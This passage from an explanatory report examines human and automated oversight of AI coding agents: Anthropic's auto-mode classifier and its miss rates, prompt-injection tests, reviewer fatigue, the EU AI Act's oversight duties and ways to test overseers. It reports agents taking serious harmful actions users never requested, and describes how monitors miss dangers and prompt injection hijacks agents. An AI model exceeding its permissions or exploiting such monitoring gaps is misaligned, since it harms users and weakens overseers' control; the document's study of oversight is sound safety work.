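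If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the classifier would stop 830 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct. That may be acceptable, because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to take over the agent's task just when it has become difficult, like a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

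In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so asking them "Do you want to overwrite the shared history?" would draw out the missing information much better than asking them to approve a line of code.

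Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have preferred to approve each action. An AI model also graded the harm.

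Another test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic paid, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. The evidence that an automated reviewer can help is clearer for Codex, OpenAI's agent, whose reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19 percent to just under 6 percent.

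Less independent evidence is available. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested other models. In one of its tests, a second automated reviewer removed one wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests. Users who meet that many false alarms may turn the reviewer off.

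In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch an instruction to install an ordinary-looking package that secretly steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would leave fewer actions to override.

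### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to get work done and also check the agent, and checking slows the work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People start to approve its actions by habit and, as with other automation, lose the awareness and practice they would need to step in.

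Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that aviation doesn't have. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, which would make the next round of checking worse. This is a hypothesis, and they don't measure it in a deployed agent.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but that doesn't show a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The colonoscopy study described earlier is more relevant, although it had no comparison group.

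The evidence that people check agents badly is stronger. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised coding agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. They fixed 27.8 percent of these defects in a first round and 51.4 percent in a second. One defect was in how a program calculated refunds, and running the supplied example again might not have exposed it. In 23 of the 71 cases, people relied on generic checks like that or asked the agent to "check" its work without telling it what to look for. The improvement in the second round suggests that people can get better at checking agents within one study.

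Approval prompts can also leave users unable to check what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that missing or inadequate human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

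*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about every action can therefore be less safe than asking about a few. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session, three of them dangerous and spread evenly. A reviewer who sees all 300 and performs like Anthropic's testers refuses 17 percent of dangerous commands among the first 50 and 5 percent after that, which stops an average of 0.21 of the three. If a filter passes on only ten actions, two of them dangerous, the reviewer stops an average of 0.34, even though the third dangerous action goes through unseen. Both results fall far short of a classifier that catches 89 percent.

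Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies:

- Before seeing the agent's recommendation, reviewers write down their own view, so that it doesn't anchor them.
- The agent finishes a whole unit of work and presents the changes together, instead of asking about each step.
- Employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from its going ahead.
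- Managers watch for warning signs, such as review times that don't increase when the work gets more complex.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and expects the person to authorise them. The difference is real, but the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people might still adapt.

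Anthropic takes the opposite position on routine approvals, arguing that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can intervene when necessary. But the two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks and fewer, better-chosen decisions for people, and Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It is still unclear whether people who no longer handle routine approvals will use the spare attention to supervise the agent or to do something else. Gan and Gan's model of declining skill, described earlier, predicts that a good automated checker will erode the skills of the person backing it up unless somebody provides practice.

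### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. A coding agent that repairs a shop's website would not normally count, but the same technology might if an employer used it to rank applicants.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people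 must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

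Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The training that Skitka and colleagues tested, described earlier, helped people resist false advice but not notice what the aid missed. Among the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the 73 percent who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were no more careful about approving actions than the rest. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more actions. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

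Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a more basic objection in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm because they let an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approved it.

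His objection applies with some force to Article 14, which lists what an overseer must be able to do but doesn't set a required detection rate. Still, it requires oversight to be effective, and a reviewer with a legal right to authority and training is better off than one without that right. Whether the duty improves safety or only makes a bad system look respectable depends on whether regulators demand proof that the oversight works.

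### How an organisation could test its overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition makes it possible to prove whether oversight works. By that standard, appointing an overseer does not by itself make oversight effective. The paper's framework lists three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening, and an organisation could test each one.

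| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Does the prompt show what the action would change, using a source other than the agent? |
| The overseer detects the problem | What share of planted errors do overseers flag? |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | How often do they name the right problem? |
| The overseer is able to act | Do they stop as many actions just before a deadline as at other times? |
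| The intervention is feasible | How long does the agent take to stop, and can anyone still undo what it did? |

The organisation first has to choose which decisions need a person. In Anthropic's data from customers' agents, Claude judged only 0.8 percent of actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask two or three times in 300 actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs, takes roughly this approach. The agent reads anything and edits the user's project files without asking. It always asks before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change to its own settings could widen its permissions. A rule like this will miss harm that builds up through many small, reversible steps, so someone also needs to review the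 finished work as a whole.

When overseers have only a few decisions to make, they can have real evidence and enough time to use it. Asking the agent whether its command is safe relies on the same judgement that produced the command, but a separate program could list the records the command would delete. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing current data next to past values and expectations. An overseer who sees that a cleanup would delete 40,000 records, when the last ten deleted fewer than 200 each, can stop it without understanding the command. The action should wait until the overseer decides, and should not go ahead just because the overseer hasn't responded in time.

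Overseers also need to be able to stop an agent without being penalised for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Recording stops may also discourage overseers from making them, but an organisation needs those records to learn from needless stops. The records should therefore go to whoever designs the prompts and rules, and stay out of performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about monitoring overseers, which they regard as workplace surveillance.

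Planted errors are the most direct way to measure misses, and Anthropic's experiment shows how to plant them without risk, by changing what the reviewer sees and not what the computer runs. But a precise measurement takes many planted errors. If overseers catch 16 of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 percent, but at one planted error per 100 reviews, planting 200 takes 20,000 reviews. Planting errors more often would be faster but would inflate the detection rate, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. A small organisation may never be able to measure its own overseers well and would have to pool results with others.

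Counting only missed bad actions would reward an overseer who stops everything. Suppose 10,000 consequential actions include 50 bad ones, and overseers stop 30 of those along with 2 percent of the good ones. They make 199 needless stops, so about one stop in eight is right. Before counting their wages, the overseers are worth having if a bad action does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless stop. Wrongly deleting a customer database easily does that much harm, but wrongly renaming a file probably doesn't. A second person can review a sample of the stops to find out which were needless, or engineers can run the stopped actions on a copy of the system.

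None of these measures shows whether a person adds anything to a good classifier. To find out, an organisation would need to randomly assign some teams to the classifier alone and others to the classifier plus a human decision on consequential actions, then compare the harm done and the work lost. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effectiveness "synergy", where people and AI together do better than either alone. Anthropic's testers added almost nothing, but they lacked the evidence and time that reviewers would have in this experiment.

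The organisation should also decide in advance what test result would be bad enough to stop letting the agent take the action. Gaube and colleagues assign decisions like this to people who are above the individual overseer and can redesign the system or enforce the rules. If nobody has that job, a failed test changes nothing, and the overseer remains responsible for actions they have little chance of stopping.
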